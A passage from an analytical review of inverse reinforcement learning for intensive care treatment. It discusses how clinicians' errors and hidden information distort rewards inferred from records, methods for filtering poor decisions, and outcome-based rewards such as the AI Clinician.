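| Pressure after breathing out | 73% | 65% |
| Oxygen concentration | 67% | 56% |

Shi and colleagues take ImpCTI's higher agreement with clinicians as a sign of success, reasoning that a program that has learned clinicians' intentions should act like them. But a program can act like clinicians without learning their intentions. ImpCTI's penalty on unusual actions pushes it towards recorded practice, and the experiments include no program that simply copies clinicians.

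The inferred reward varied with measurements such as breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pH, and hardly at all with age or sex. This makes it more plausible that the reward reflects what clinicians attend to, but a link with blood oxygen does not show that the reward favours the right oxygen level.

Agreement with clinicians is an odd measure for a system meant to improve care, because a program that always agreed with them would change nothing. This difficulty appears when Shi and colleagues discuss individual patients. They count DeepVent's tendency to recommend lower settings as a departure from clinicians' intentions, but when ImpCTI recommended less oxygen than a clinician who had picked the highest range, they describe it as putting safety first. Either program may have been right, but comparing its recommendations with clinicians' choices can't show whether it was.

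Liu and colleagues write that the only measure that matters is whether using a reinforcement learning program improves clinical outcomes. They reviewed 21 studies of such programs in critical care and found that nobody had yet tested one prospectively, on new patients. Shi and colleagues' experiments with ImpCTI don't show that it improves outcomes either. The program could have made care better or worse only where it differed from clinicians, which it did on 9% to 33% of choices, depending on the setting. The paper doesn't report how patients fared in those cases.

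## Clinicians' errors inside the inferred reward

If a clinician's choice came partly from a mistake, and the decision model has no term for that kind of mistake, the mistake becomes part of the inferred reward as if it were a preference. A program that maximises this reward may then repeat the mistake with later patients more consistently than the clinicians did.

How much clinicians' errors damage the inferred reward depends on the kind of error. This section covers errors of judgement: random slips, false beliefs about benefit, short-sighted planning and unequal treatment of patient groups. It does not cover payment, protocols or lack of skill, which also shape what clinicians do.

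### Random slips

A clinician who means to order a drug may forget, or tick the wrong box. Suppose the drug has a net value of +2, so that the noisy-choice model with β = 1 predicts treatment 88% of the time. If distraction turns one decision in ten into a coin toss, the treatment rate falls to 84%, and the analyst infers a value of 1.68. For a drug with a net value of +5, the rate falls from 99% to 94%, and the inferred value is 2.82. Slips shrink the inferred differences in value, especially large ones, but both drugs still have positive inferred values and the better one still ranks first.

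Skalse and Abate (2022) prove a general version of this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An analyst who assumes the noisy-choice rule will infer a reward that gives the correct best policies as long as clinicians choose the best action in each state more often than any other, even if their less common choices don't follow the rule. The proof assumes unlimited data and a correct forecast of how patients respond. An analyst who instead assumes that clinicians always choose the best action has no such guarantee if their behavior departs from that assumption at all.

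### False beliefs about benefit

Suppose a clinician values avoiding a death at 100 and puts the burden of a drug, such as its side effects, at 4. The clinician believes that the drug cuts the risk of death by 6 percentage points, so its net value is:

0.06 × 100 − 4 = +2

The noisy-choice model with β = 1 again predicts treatment 88% of the time, but the true benefit is only 2 percentage points. A clinician with the same values and a correct belief about the benefit would score the drug at 0.02 × 100 − 4 = −2 and give it to 12% of patients.

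An analyst who knows the true benefit from trials, and assumes that the clinician knows it too, has to find some other reason for the 88%. If the analyst also knows the burden, the only number left to adjust is V, the value of avoiding a death:

0.02 × V − 4 = +2, so V = 300

The clinician's threefold overestimate of the benefit triples the value that the inferred reward places on a life. A new drug then becomes available with a true benefit of 3 points and the same burden.

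| Drug | True benefit | Net value with the clinician's own values | Net value with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 points | −2 | +2 |
| New | 3 points | −1 | +5 |

A program that maximises the inferred reward recommends both drugs to everyone. By the clinician's own values, neither is worth giving.

Fixing a different number doesn't help. If the analyst fixes the value of avoiding a death, V, at 100, the inferred burden is zero and the new drug is worth +3. If the analyst fixes neither number, any V of 100 or more fits, with a burden of 0.02 × V − 2. The new drug is then worth 0.01 × V + 2, which is at least +3.

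Checking the inferred reward against later choices may not expose the problem either. If the clinician also overestimates the new drug's benefit threefold, at 9 points, they will value the drug at +5 and prescribe it 99% of the time, exactly as the inferred reward predicts. The reward would pass this test while giving advice that the clinician would reject if properly informed.

### Short-sighted planning

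Giving fluid might add 3 points now, because it raises blood pressure, and subtract 5 points tomorrow, when the fluid collects in the lungs, for a total of −2. A clinician who gives tomorrow's harm only 40% of its weight values the fluid at 3 − 0.4 × 5 = +1 and gives it 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes that the clinician weighs tomorrow's harm fully will conclude that fluid in the lungs subtracts only 2 points.

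The program can plan further ahead than the clinician and still recommend the fluid, because its penalty for the later harm is too small. The same penalty can also make it withhold a useful treatment. Suppose a different drug would keep the lungs clear at an immediate burden of 3. The drug is worth 5 − 3 = +2, but the program values it at 2 − 3 = −1 and withholds it.

People may also not discount at a constant rate, as standard IRL assumes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Some IRL methods allow for approximately hyperbolic discounting, and others for people who avoid or seek risk.

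### Unequal treatment of patient groups

Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill and would benefit equally from a drug, but clinicians give it to 88% of group A and 40% of group B. At β = 1, the inferred value of treatment is +2 for group A and −0.41 for group B. A program that maximises this reward treats everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which widens the gap in treatment rates from 48 percentage points to 100.

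This can happen whenever the recorded state includes group membership or something that tracks it closely, such as language or type of insurance. If the analyst removes all such variables and the groups are the same size, the pooled treatment rate is 64%, the inferred value is +0.58, and the program recommends treating everyone. But these variables are hard to remove when a record holds hundreds of variables, and some of these also carry medical information.

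The records don't show why clinicians treat group B less. Clinicians may wrongly believe that the drug works less well in that group, or they may give less weight to its suffering. An analyst can keep the second possibility from affecting the inferred reward by requiring that relief have the same value in both groups, but this requirement is a moral premise that has to come from outside the records.

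### Why behaviour can't separate values from irrationality

An analyst cannot learn both clinicians' aims and their errors from behaviour alone, however much data is available. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, even for an analyst who prefers simple explanations. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the analyst already knows a person's policy and environment perfectly. The analyst then has to split the policy into a reward and a planner, which here contains all of the person's skill and bias.

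Any reward fits any policy, because for every policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation.

Take clinicians who always give a vasopressor when blood pressure is below 65 and never otherwise. Three absurd explanations fit them perfectly:

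- They want nothing, and follow the rule whatever the reward.
- They get 1 point for each action that follows the rule and 0 for any other, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward.
- They lose 1 point for each action that follows the rule, and always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof compares the length of these explanations with the length of the policy. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward produces the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the policy. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy and a few fixed instructions, so it is close to the shortest possible, and a preference for simplicity can't rule it out.

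A second result is that any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that is about as simple. If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, then reversing both also fits, because the person now has the opposite reward but pursues it in the opposite way. The description grows only by the instructions for the two reversals. For example, "clinicians want patients to live and are fairly good at it" is about as simple as "clinicians want patients to die and are very bad at it".

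Both results assume a programming language in which these basic operations are short, since someone could contrive a language that makes any chosen explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. Their evidence includes disagreement between cultures and between individuals about what counts as rational. The reversal result doesn't depend on this conjecture.

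This ambiguity is worse than the one described earlier, which Cao and colleagues could reduce by observing behavior under the same aims in different environments. Their method requires a known model of how the person turns aims into decisions. When that model is unknown too, observing more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that if an analyst can't rule out any reward, every policy a program could follow will, under some reward, fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

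People often agree when they judge each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as the belief that clinicians don't want their patients to die. That belief rules out the reversed explanation, but it doesn't settle the choice between a value of 100 with an exaggerated benefit and a value of 300 with a correct one, because a real clinician could fit either description.

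To settle that choice, the analyst needs a further assumption or a different kind of evidence. The analyst could ask the clinician how much benefit they expect from the drug. If the answer is 6 points, then 0.06 × V − 4 = 2, and V is 100. This works only if the stated belief is the one that guided the prescribing.

### When the decision model is slightly wrong

Analysts will never have a perfect decision model, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. In a 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate showed that none of the standard models guarantees the correct optimal policies if the analyst is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the state. They presumed that small mistakes would do little harm and left the question for later work.

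Skalse and Abate's later results, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), were less reassuring. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, no analyst using a standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same holds for any error in the assumed effects of actions, which includes the case of a clinician with slightly false beliefs about a drug.

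The reason is the bonuses that cancel out over time, the Φ terms in Fu and colleagues' example. Suppose clinicians discount by 0.98 per step and the analyst assumes 0.99. At 0.99, a scheme that attaches a Φ of 1,000 to normal blood pressure changes no behaviour, so the analyst cannot rule it out from the records. At 0.98, the terms no longer cancel and leave 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 points, for every later step at normal pressure, which could outweigh all the clinicians' real aims.

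Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. If clinicians treat 501 of 1,000 similar patients, the inferred reward is slightly higher for treating than for waiting, and if they treat 499, it is slightly lower. The distance measure ignores the overall size of a reward, so it counts this difference as a complete reversal even though the clinicians were close to indifferent in both cases.

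These theorems describe the worst case. A sensible analyst would reject a reward with a hidden bonus of 1,000, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the allowed rewards might avoid some of the problem, provided the true reward is still among them. They also cite experiments in which a wrong decision model led to large errors in the reward and a more accurate model reduced them. Better models of clinicians are therefore worth building, but a model that is almost right may still produce a reward with large errors.

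### Inferring a reward when nobody is optimal

An alternative is to stop modelling how clinicians err and assume only a limit on how badly they do. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach. For each demonstrator k, the analyst states a number ε, the most by which that person's policy could fall short of the best one. A reward r is *feasible* if it respects the limit:

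best total possible under r − demonstrator k's total under r ≤ ε for k

The analyst keeps the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

In the drug example, the burden is fixed at 4 and the true benefit is 2 points. Under the clinician's own values, the best policy is never to treat, which scores 0. The clinician treats 88% of the time, which scores 0.88 × −2, or −1.76, so the true shortfall is 1.76. If the analyst sets ε at 2, the feasible values of avoiding a death run from about 86 to 1,030. This range includes the true value of 100, but it doesn't settle whether to give the new drug, which is worth giving only if the value is above 133.

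Suppose a second clinician has the same values but knows the true benefit, and treats 12% of the time, for a shortfall of 0.24. With ε set at 0.3, the feasible values range from 75 to about 217. The values that satisfy both limits range from about 86 to 217, which is much narrower than before but still includes values above and below 133.

If an analyst trusts the first clinician too much, setting ε at 0.5 with no second clinician, the range is about 170 to 410. It excludes the true value, and every value in it favours the new drug. The range can be relied on to contain the true value only if the limits are correct, and a clinician's shortfall depends on the reward the analyst is trying to find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that valid limits may be unavailable. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance.

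When the limits hold, Kim and colleagues prove that a group of poor demonstrators can be enough to recover rewards under which the best policy is optimal or nearly so. Between them, the demonstrators must cover enough of the task to rule out each wrong reward. In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each knowing a different one. Under the reward recovered from one demonstrator, the best policy fell 0.389 short of optimal. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. With a maximum entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the demonstrators' combined habits. The hospital equivalent would be a set of specialists who each handle a different problem well. Differences between them would not reveal a false belief that they all share.

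The feasible set also contains useless rewards, such as one that gives every action the same score. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. In the example with one clinician and a coin toss as the baseline, the clinician treats more often than the coin does, so this rule would pick the highest value in the range and recommend the new drug.

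### Evidence that errors are systematic

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, provide strong evidence that clinicians' errors are more systematic than slips. These problems would be minor if the errors were mostly slips. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015, and asked whether physicians tested the right patients for a blocked heart artery. The tests were stress tests, which strain the heart under monitoring, and catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries.

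Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a program to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 characteristics known at the start of the visit, and applied it to patients who were not in its training data. They used the program only to identify groups in which physicians might be making mistakes. They then looked at what happened to the patients to decide whether physicians actually were.

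They found both too much testing and too little. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with $46,000 in the highest fifth. Yet physicians tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. When the researchers sorted untested patients into ten levels of risk, 15.6% of those at the top level had a serious cardiac event or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk reaches 2%. The top level held only 0.15% of untested patients, but all of the top four levels, which together held 6.9%, met that threshold.

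Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether physicians had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for invasive treatment. They excluded patients with signs of this, and found that many of the rest had not even had an electrocardiogram, a cheap and painless recording of the heartbeat. They also used a natural experiment. Staff on some shifts test more than others, and a patient's arrival time largely determines which staff are on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower over the next year, a relative fall of 32%. Across all patients, more testing made no significant difference.

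Payment for each test could explain the excess tests but not the missing ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, although they call this part of the evidence suggestive. An analyst who assumed that physicians estimate risk correctly would need another explanation for the extra tests, perhaps that physicians value finding a blockage more in a patient with chest pain than in one with nausea. A program that maximised a reward inferred this way would keep missing the same patients.

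*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) gives similar evidence for unequal treatment. Actors played patients with chest pain from matched scripts, and 720 physicians each watched one recording and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterisation. The referral rate was 90.6% for white men, black men and white women alike, but 78.8% for black women. The study is old and used recordings instead of real patients, but the researchers controlled the medical information, so an unrecorded symptom can't account for the gap.

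At β = 1, these rates give an inferred value of about 2.27 for referring a patient in the first three groups and 1.31 for referring a black woman. Both are positive, so a program that maximised this reward would refer everyone, eliminating the disparity. But if a hospital short of places subtracted 1.5 from the value of each referral, the program would refer everyone except the black women.

### Error or missing information

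In ordinary records, an apparent error may be a good decision based on something that nobody wrote down. For example, Mullainathan and Obermeyer's program did not use electrocardiograms, which physicians had seen but were available for only some patients. When they added the recordings for those patients, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all of the untested patients who had seemed most at risk. If the original predictions had been right, testing the high-risk patients whom physicians had not tested would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that physicians found. Counting every disagreement with the program as a mistake would have greatly exaggerated the physicians' errors.

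Simulations by Benac and colleagues show how hidden information can make an expert's choices look like poor judgement. In one, an expert steered left or right according to a signal missing from the data. Conventional IRL predicted 67.9% of the expert's actions near the turning point, while their method, which allows for missing information, predicted 99.6%. The method's adjustments were also larger when more information was hidden. They averaged 1.2 when one signal determined one turn, 1.1 when one signal determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate signals determined two turns.

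The simulated experts were nearly optimal by design, so these tests show that the method responds to missing information but not that it can distinguish missing information from error. The adjustments that remained in the intensive care data, even with every recorded measurement included, could reflect missing information or error.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. Suppose clinicians give a drug to 88 of 100 patients who look alike in the records. A program that recommends it to all 100 improves care for the other 12 if they went without it because of slips, but harms them if the clinicians saw signs at the bedside that the drug would hurt them. An analyst who deletes those 12 decisions as mistakes before inferring the reward takes the same risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check their own assumption about mistakes because they knew what happened to the untested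 patients and because testing varied from shift to shift for reasons unrelated to the patients.

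## Filtering out bad decisions before inferring the goal

If poor decisions distort an inferred reward, an analyst could remove them and infer the reward from the rest. But the analyst needs a way to recognise poor decisions before knowing what clinicians were aiming for. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) explains that some earlier methods needed people to rank the demonstrations, some needed a score for how likely each one was to come from an expert, and one assumed that the errors followed a bell curve. Hospital records don't come with rankings or scores, so researchers have looked for other standards, such as what most clinicians do, rules about vital signs, or doctors' discharge notes.

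### Dropping trajectories that depart from the consensus

Bovenzi and colleagues take their standard from the treatment records themselves. Their data come from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston intensive care database, and cover 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. The method has four steps:

1. Fit maximum entropy IRL to all the trajectories, which gives each patient state a reward between −1 and 1.
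2. For each recorded action, calculate the average reward of the states it tends to lead to next. Subtract this from the same average for the best available action. The difference is the action's shortfall.
3. Average the shortfalls over each trajectory, rank the trajectories, and drop the worst half.
4. Fit IRL again to the trajectories that remain.

Suppose that, for a patient in a certain state, fluids lead to states with an average reward of 0.2 and a vasopressor leads to states with an average of 0.5. A clinician who gives fluids has a shortfall of 0.3. If the clinician chooses the best action at the patient's other two steps, the average shortfall over the three steps is 0.1. The paper converts this to a score of exp(−0.1), or about 0.90, which ranks trajectories in the same order as the average shortfall.

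The score accounts only for the next step, so a vasopressor that keeps the kidneys working overnight would count as a mistake if fluids produced a slightly better state at the next reading. The method may therefore drop some trajectories that contain good decisions whose benefits came later.

Pruning changed the inferred reward more than losing data alone would. In the 25 lowest-rated states for low blood pressure, the average level of ALT, an enzyme that rises when the liver is damaged, rose from 400 to 813 units per litre after pruning. When the researchers instead dropped half the trajectories at random, the average rose only from 308 to 326. They ran the random test only once, but the difference is large.

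It is less clear that the reward improved. In the 25 highest-rated states, mean arterial pressure improved only slightly, from 68.6 to 68.8. With the strictest filtering, which apparently kept only a fifth of the trajectories, the average heart rate in those states rose from 77 to 103 beats a minute and lactate rose from 1.9 to 2.1. A fast heartbeat and higher lactate are odd in the states that clinicians supposedly want most.

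### Marking the method with its own reward

Bovenzi and colleagues report that policies learned after pruning earned more reward for patients with low blood pressure. This evidence is circular because the gain is measured in learned reward. The method uses a first reward to decide which trajectories to drop, then learns a second reward from those that remain. A higher total means that treatment is closer to what the method has defined as consensus, not that patients are healthier.

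Another check has the same problem. Trajectories with the worst scores tended to end in worse states, but "worse" again means a lower learned reward. Even on this measure, the final states of the low-blood-pressure trajectories stopped improving with score above the bottom 20%. The main analysis dropped the bottom 50%, so most of the trajectories it removed ended about as well as those it kept.

Death in hospital is a more independent check because the learned reward does not use it. Bovenzi and colleagues found no significant association between pruning and death for either low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). They argue that death is only one outcome, and not the most nuanced, and that patients start in different conditions. They suggest that a return to normal vital signs or the length of the hospital stay might be more informative, but leave this to future work.

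This reply is reasonable, since a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no connection, and the test didn't adjust for how ill patients were at the start. But the study offers no other outcome in place of death, so it gives no independent evidence that the dropped decisions were worse for patients.

Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate first model could make the method prune good data. They suggest running IRL from several random starting points and dropping only the trajectories that always rank near the bottom, or pruning a little at a time over more rounds. This would help with errors that vary from run to run. If most clinicians prefer the wrong treatment, though, every run will learn that preference.

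Pruning can also drop good decisions that look poor only because the records are incomplete. In a cancer simulation, Benac and colleagues kept the expert's decisions the same but hid more and more of the patient's condition from the program. Conventional IRL's accuracy in predicting those decisions fell from 93.7% to 87.9%.

Consensus may be more useful for finding unequal care. In the low-blood-pressure data, the difference in reward before and after pruning was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026). The sepsis data showed no significant racial difference, although the paper's introduction attributes the finding to the sepsis data. Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients with low blood pressure would benefit more from consensus treatment.

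The method could plausibly detect such a disparity. It defines states by vital signs and laboratory results, not race, and 86% of the patients with low blood pressure were White. If clinicians treated Black patients worse than White patients with similar readings, the Black patients' care would appear as a departure from the consensus. But the difference is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1, and the "benefit" is again measured in learned reward. The gap between single and married patients was larger, at 0.0138, and the researchers suggest that having someone to speak up for the patient may explain it.

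### Giving poor decisions less weight

An analyst who doesn't want to discard whole trajectories can instead give some decisions less influence. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, does this with a quality signal z, which might come from results, confidence estimates or some other evaluation. One of the methods in this dissertation converts the signal into a weight:

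w = 1 / (1 + exp(−αz))

The number α controls how sharply the weight responds to quality. At α = 1, a decision with a quality of 2 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a quality of −2 gets 0.12. Islam developed the method for students using tutoring software and also tested it on three sets of hospital records concerning septic shock, a severe form of sepsis. In the tutoring data, adding imperfect demonstrations without ranking them worsened performance, while adding them with weights improved it.

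Islam argues that this kind of ranking differs from a reward because it determines which decisions to trust, not what to optimise. In practice, the two are hard to separate. In the example of 100 similar patients, clinicians gave 80 a vasopressor and chose to wait with the other 20. If the quality signal gives each decision to treat a weight of 0.12 and each decision to wait a weight of 0.88, the weighted treatment rate falls from 80% to 35%, which reverses the inferred preference. A signal that can do this needs as much justification as a hand-written reward.

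### Labelling bad steps with clinical rules

In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) get their quality signal from rules they wrote with clinical experts. They argue that recognising a clearly bad decision is easier than defining the best one. They tested the method on diabetes and on 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, whose treatment they divided into four-hour steps. The sepsis rules use lactate, mean arterial pressure and the SOFA score, which measures the severity of organ failure.

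One rule labels a step as bad if, afterwards, the SOFA score has risen, lactate has risen to at least 4, and mean arterial pressure is below 70 or above 80. Another gives a step one point for each sign of deterioration (a rising SOFA score, lactate rising above 2, or pressure falling below 65). It then groups similar patients and labels a step as bad if it has more points than the group's average.

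The comparison within groups is meant to avoid blaming clinicians when a patient was likely to get worse under any treatment, but it only partly succeeds. If the group's average is 0.6 points, a single sign of deterioration is enough to label the step as bad, even if the clinician chose the best treatment available and the patient was unlucky.

The program uses these labels to build three policies. A "nonoptimal" policy copies the steps labeled bad. An "optimal" policy imitates the remaining steps, while a second neural network pushes it away from the bad ones. A "suboptimal" policy mixes the two. For sepsis, it chooses the optimal policy's action half the time.

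All three policies then choose treatments for a separate set of recorded patients. The program trains a reward function to give the optimal policy's choices the highest total and the nonoptimal policy's the lowest. For any pair, part of the penalty during training is:

−log σ(total for the better trajectory − total for the worse one)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Islam's weights, with α set to 1. The penalty is 0.69 if the totals are equal and 0.05 if the better trajectory's total is 3 higher. Finally, the program searches for a treatment policy that maximises the learned reward.

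The three policies act on the same recorded patient states, so choosing a different treatment doesn't change what happens to the patient next. The comparisons can train the reward to distinguish the optimal policy's treatments from the nonoptimal policy's, but they can't show whether patients would have done better.

| Policy for sepsis | Estimated mortality | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
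| Clinicians | 21.36% | 37,915 |
| Best competing program | 14.76% | 1,266 |
| Smart Imitator | 11.87% | 860 |

Perera and colleagues conclude that Smart Imitator could substantially improve survival. But the effective sample size is only 860 treatment steps, about 2% of the 37,915 in the test data.

The mortality estimate is also indirect. The researchers grouped patient trajectories by expected return (the total reward the learned policy would be expected to earn) and calculated the death rate in each group. Patients with better readings are likely to have higher returns and less likely to die, whatever treatment they get. The low figure could therefore partly reflect how ill the patients were.

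The larger problem is that Smart Imitator's reward still depends on measurements and thresholds that its designers chose to stand for good care. One attraction of IRL was that designers wouldn't have to make that choice. Here they make it in the labelling rules, which use SOFA, lactate and blood pressure to determine which steps are bad. The bad steps shape all three policies, and the policies are used to train the reward. The best competing program had a hand-written reward that used deaths and clinical criteria similar to those in the first rule.

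Perera and colleagues report that their learned reward is higher for survivors, even though the program was not given data on which patients died. This is reassuring about the labels but unsurprising, because organ failure often worsens before death. Smart Imitator also recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. The researchers cite clinical trials in support, but the rules' penalties for low blood pressure could also have contributed to this. If a treatment corrects the readings without helping the patient, these rules will still classify it as good care.

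### Learning from what doctors write at discharge

Vital signs leave out much of what doctors consider when they judge how well a treatment went. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* turns to discharge summaries, in which doctors describe a patient's illness, treatment and recovery. A language model reads each summary and scores the stay from 1 to 5:

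| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid or possibly preventable decline |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting complications, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also gives a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment. The program then compares pairs of patients. It assumes that the probability of preferring trajectory i to trajectory j is:

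exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Here R is a trajectory's total reward, so this is the noisy-choice rule applied to whole hospital stays. The program adjusts the reward until stays with higher scores tend to have higher totals. Each pair's weight is the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance scores. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2.16, while a pair whose scores differ by one point and whose relevance scores are both 0.5 has a weight of 0.25.

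Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and the clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time, so the model can apply the scale about as consistently as clinicians can. But the clinicians used the same scoring instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that the scale itself is right.

The main study used 25,370 intensive care stays. To test the resulting policy, the researchers measured how far each patient's treatment was from the policy's recommendations and whether that distance was linked to the patient's outcome. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity. The table shows the difference in outcome associated with treatment one standard deviation further from each policy.

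| Outcome | Policy from notes | Policy from survival alone | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | 62% higher | 65% higher | 1% lower |
| Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | 0.84 fewer | 0.62 fewer | 0.21 more |
| Hours until shock resolved | 7.8 more | 5.1 more | 4.2 fewer |
| Fluid per four-hour step | 61 ml more | 18 ml more | 15 ml more |

Agreement with the policy from notes was about as closely linked to survival as agreement with a policy trained on survival alone, and more closely linked to recovery. The same pattern appeared, mostly with smaller differences, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. These links are better evidence than a gain in learned reward, because the researchers measured the outcomes separately.

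It is still weak evidence that following the policy would help. The random policy's doses don't depend on the patient's condition, yet patients whose treatment was further from it came out of shock about four hours sooner. This is probably because random doses are often high, so the patients whose treatment was furthest from them needed little treatment and were less ill to begin with. The same difference in illness could make any policy that favours low doses look good. It would also help explain the fluid result, because patients whose treatment was far from a low-dose policy would mostly be those who got high doses. The paper describes its results as associations, not causal effects.

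The scores also contain value judgements. Every death ranks below every survival, so the scale builds in a preference for survival, much as a reward based on mortality would. A slow death ranks above a sudden one, which some patients would dispute. Under the instructions, a move to hospice care or a plan not to escalate treatment strongly favours a score of 3. A patient who chose and received comfort care instead of further treatment would therefore count as a poor result.

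A stay can also get a good score for reasons unrelated to the treatments the program is learning about. In one published example, a patient with low blood pressure briefly needed a vasopressor, had two stents placed in blocked heart arteries and went home. The model gave the stay a 4, with a relevance of 0.82, and its output included both the short vasopressor course and the stents. The program controls only fluids and vasopressors, so its reward may credit them with a recovery that owed a good deal to the stents.

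### Outliers and shared errors

Comparing prescriptions with usual practice is an established way to catch prescribing mistakes. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes MedAware, a commercial system that learns from past records which prescriptions are likely for a given kind of patient, then flags any that are very unlikely. When Gordon Schiff and colleagues checked its alerts against patients' charts, about three-quarters were valid, and three-quarters of those were clinically useful. *Machine learning for medication error detection* lists a prospective evaluation of this kind of system in which 85% of alerts were clinically valid.

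In these studies experts reviewed the alerts, so the system only had to find prescriptions worth checking. Consensus pruning treats unusual trajectories as poor ones and removes them without such a review. Neither approach can flag a mistake that most clinicians make, because the mistake is the usual practice. Kim and colleagues describe a similar weakness in standard IRL, which tends to give frequent actions a high reward even when they are not the best.

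Filtering can remove good decisions, as the earlier example of the drug with an overestimated benefit shows. Clinicians with the false belief gave the drug to 88% of patients and well-informed ones gave it to 12%, although by their shared values it wasn't worth giving. Suppose three-quarters of the clinicians on a ward have the false belief, and all of them treat similar patients who need one decision each. Out of 100 patients, 69 get the drug and 31 don't. IRL infers that treatment is better, so the 31 decisions to withhold the drug have the largest shortfalls, even though well-informed clinicians made 22 of them.

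Dropping the worst half of the trajectories removes all 31 patients who didn't get the drug and 19 who did, leaving 50 who all got it. This removes the disagreement in the records that might have made an analyst suspicious, and the program recommends the drug with more apparent certainty.

If three-quarters of the clinicians are well informed instead, the numbers are reversed, so 31 patients get the drug, 22 of them from clinicians with the false belief. Pruning correctly removes those decisions. The method and the degree of disagreement in the records are the same on both wards, so pruning helps on the second only because the majority there happens to be right.

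In practice, the majority of clinicians can be wrong. In the emergency department that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, physicians left most of the highest-risk patients untested. A program that learned from the consensus there could have treated the decisions to test those patients as outliers and discarded them, when it should have copied them. The untested patients' later outcomes exposed the problem, which comparing clinicians' choices could not have done.

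## Rewards defined by patient outcomes and how they can be gamed

Patients' later outcomes showed that the emergency physicians were missing high-risk patients. A designer can also use such outcomes to define the reward. The main advantage is that the reward then does not depend on how closely a treatment resembles current practice, so it can expose a harmful habit that most clinicians share. A reward inferred from clinicians would probably include the same habit as a preference.

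In the example of the drug whose benefit clinicians overestimated threefold, IRL explained their prescriptions by tripling the value of avoiding a death. A program rewarded for survival would instead compare outcomes in treated and untreated patients and, with good enough data, find the true 2-point reduction in deaths, whatever the clinicians believed. The designer would still have to decide how heavily to penalize the drug's side effects.

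Intensive care is a plausible place to look for clinicians' mistaken habits. Liu and colleagues report that only 9% of treatment recommendations there rest on randomised trials, and that the vast majority of trials in the field have negative findings. Clinicians therefore treat similar patients differently, and hospitals record how those patients fare.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn from these differences is the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes how they built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, the Boston database. They split each patient's care, up to 72 hours of it, into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables, and grouped similar steps into 750 states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels,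 including zero, which gave 25 combinations.

The program estimated how patients respond to treatment by counting how often each treatment combination in each state led to each later state. It excluded any change that appeared fewer than five times. It gave a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The program then searched for the combination with the highest long-run value in each state.

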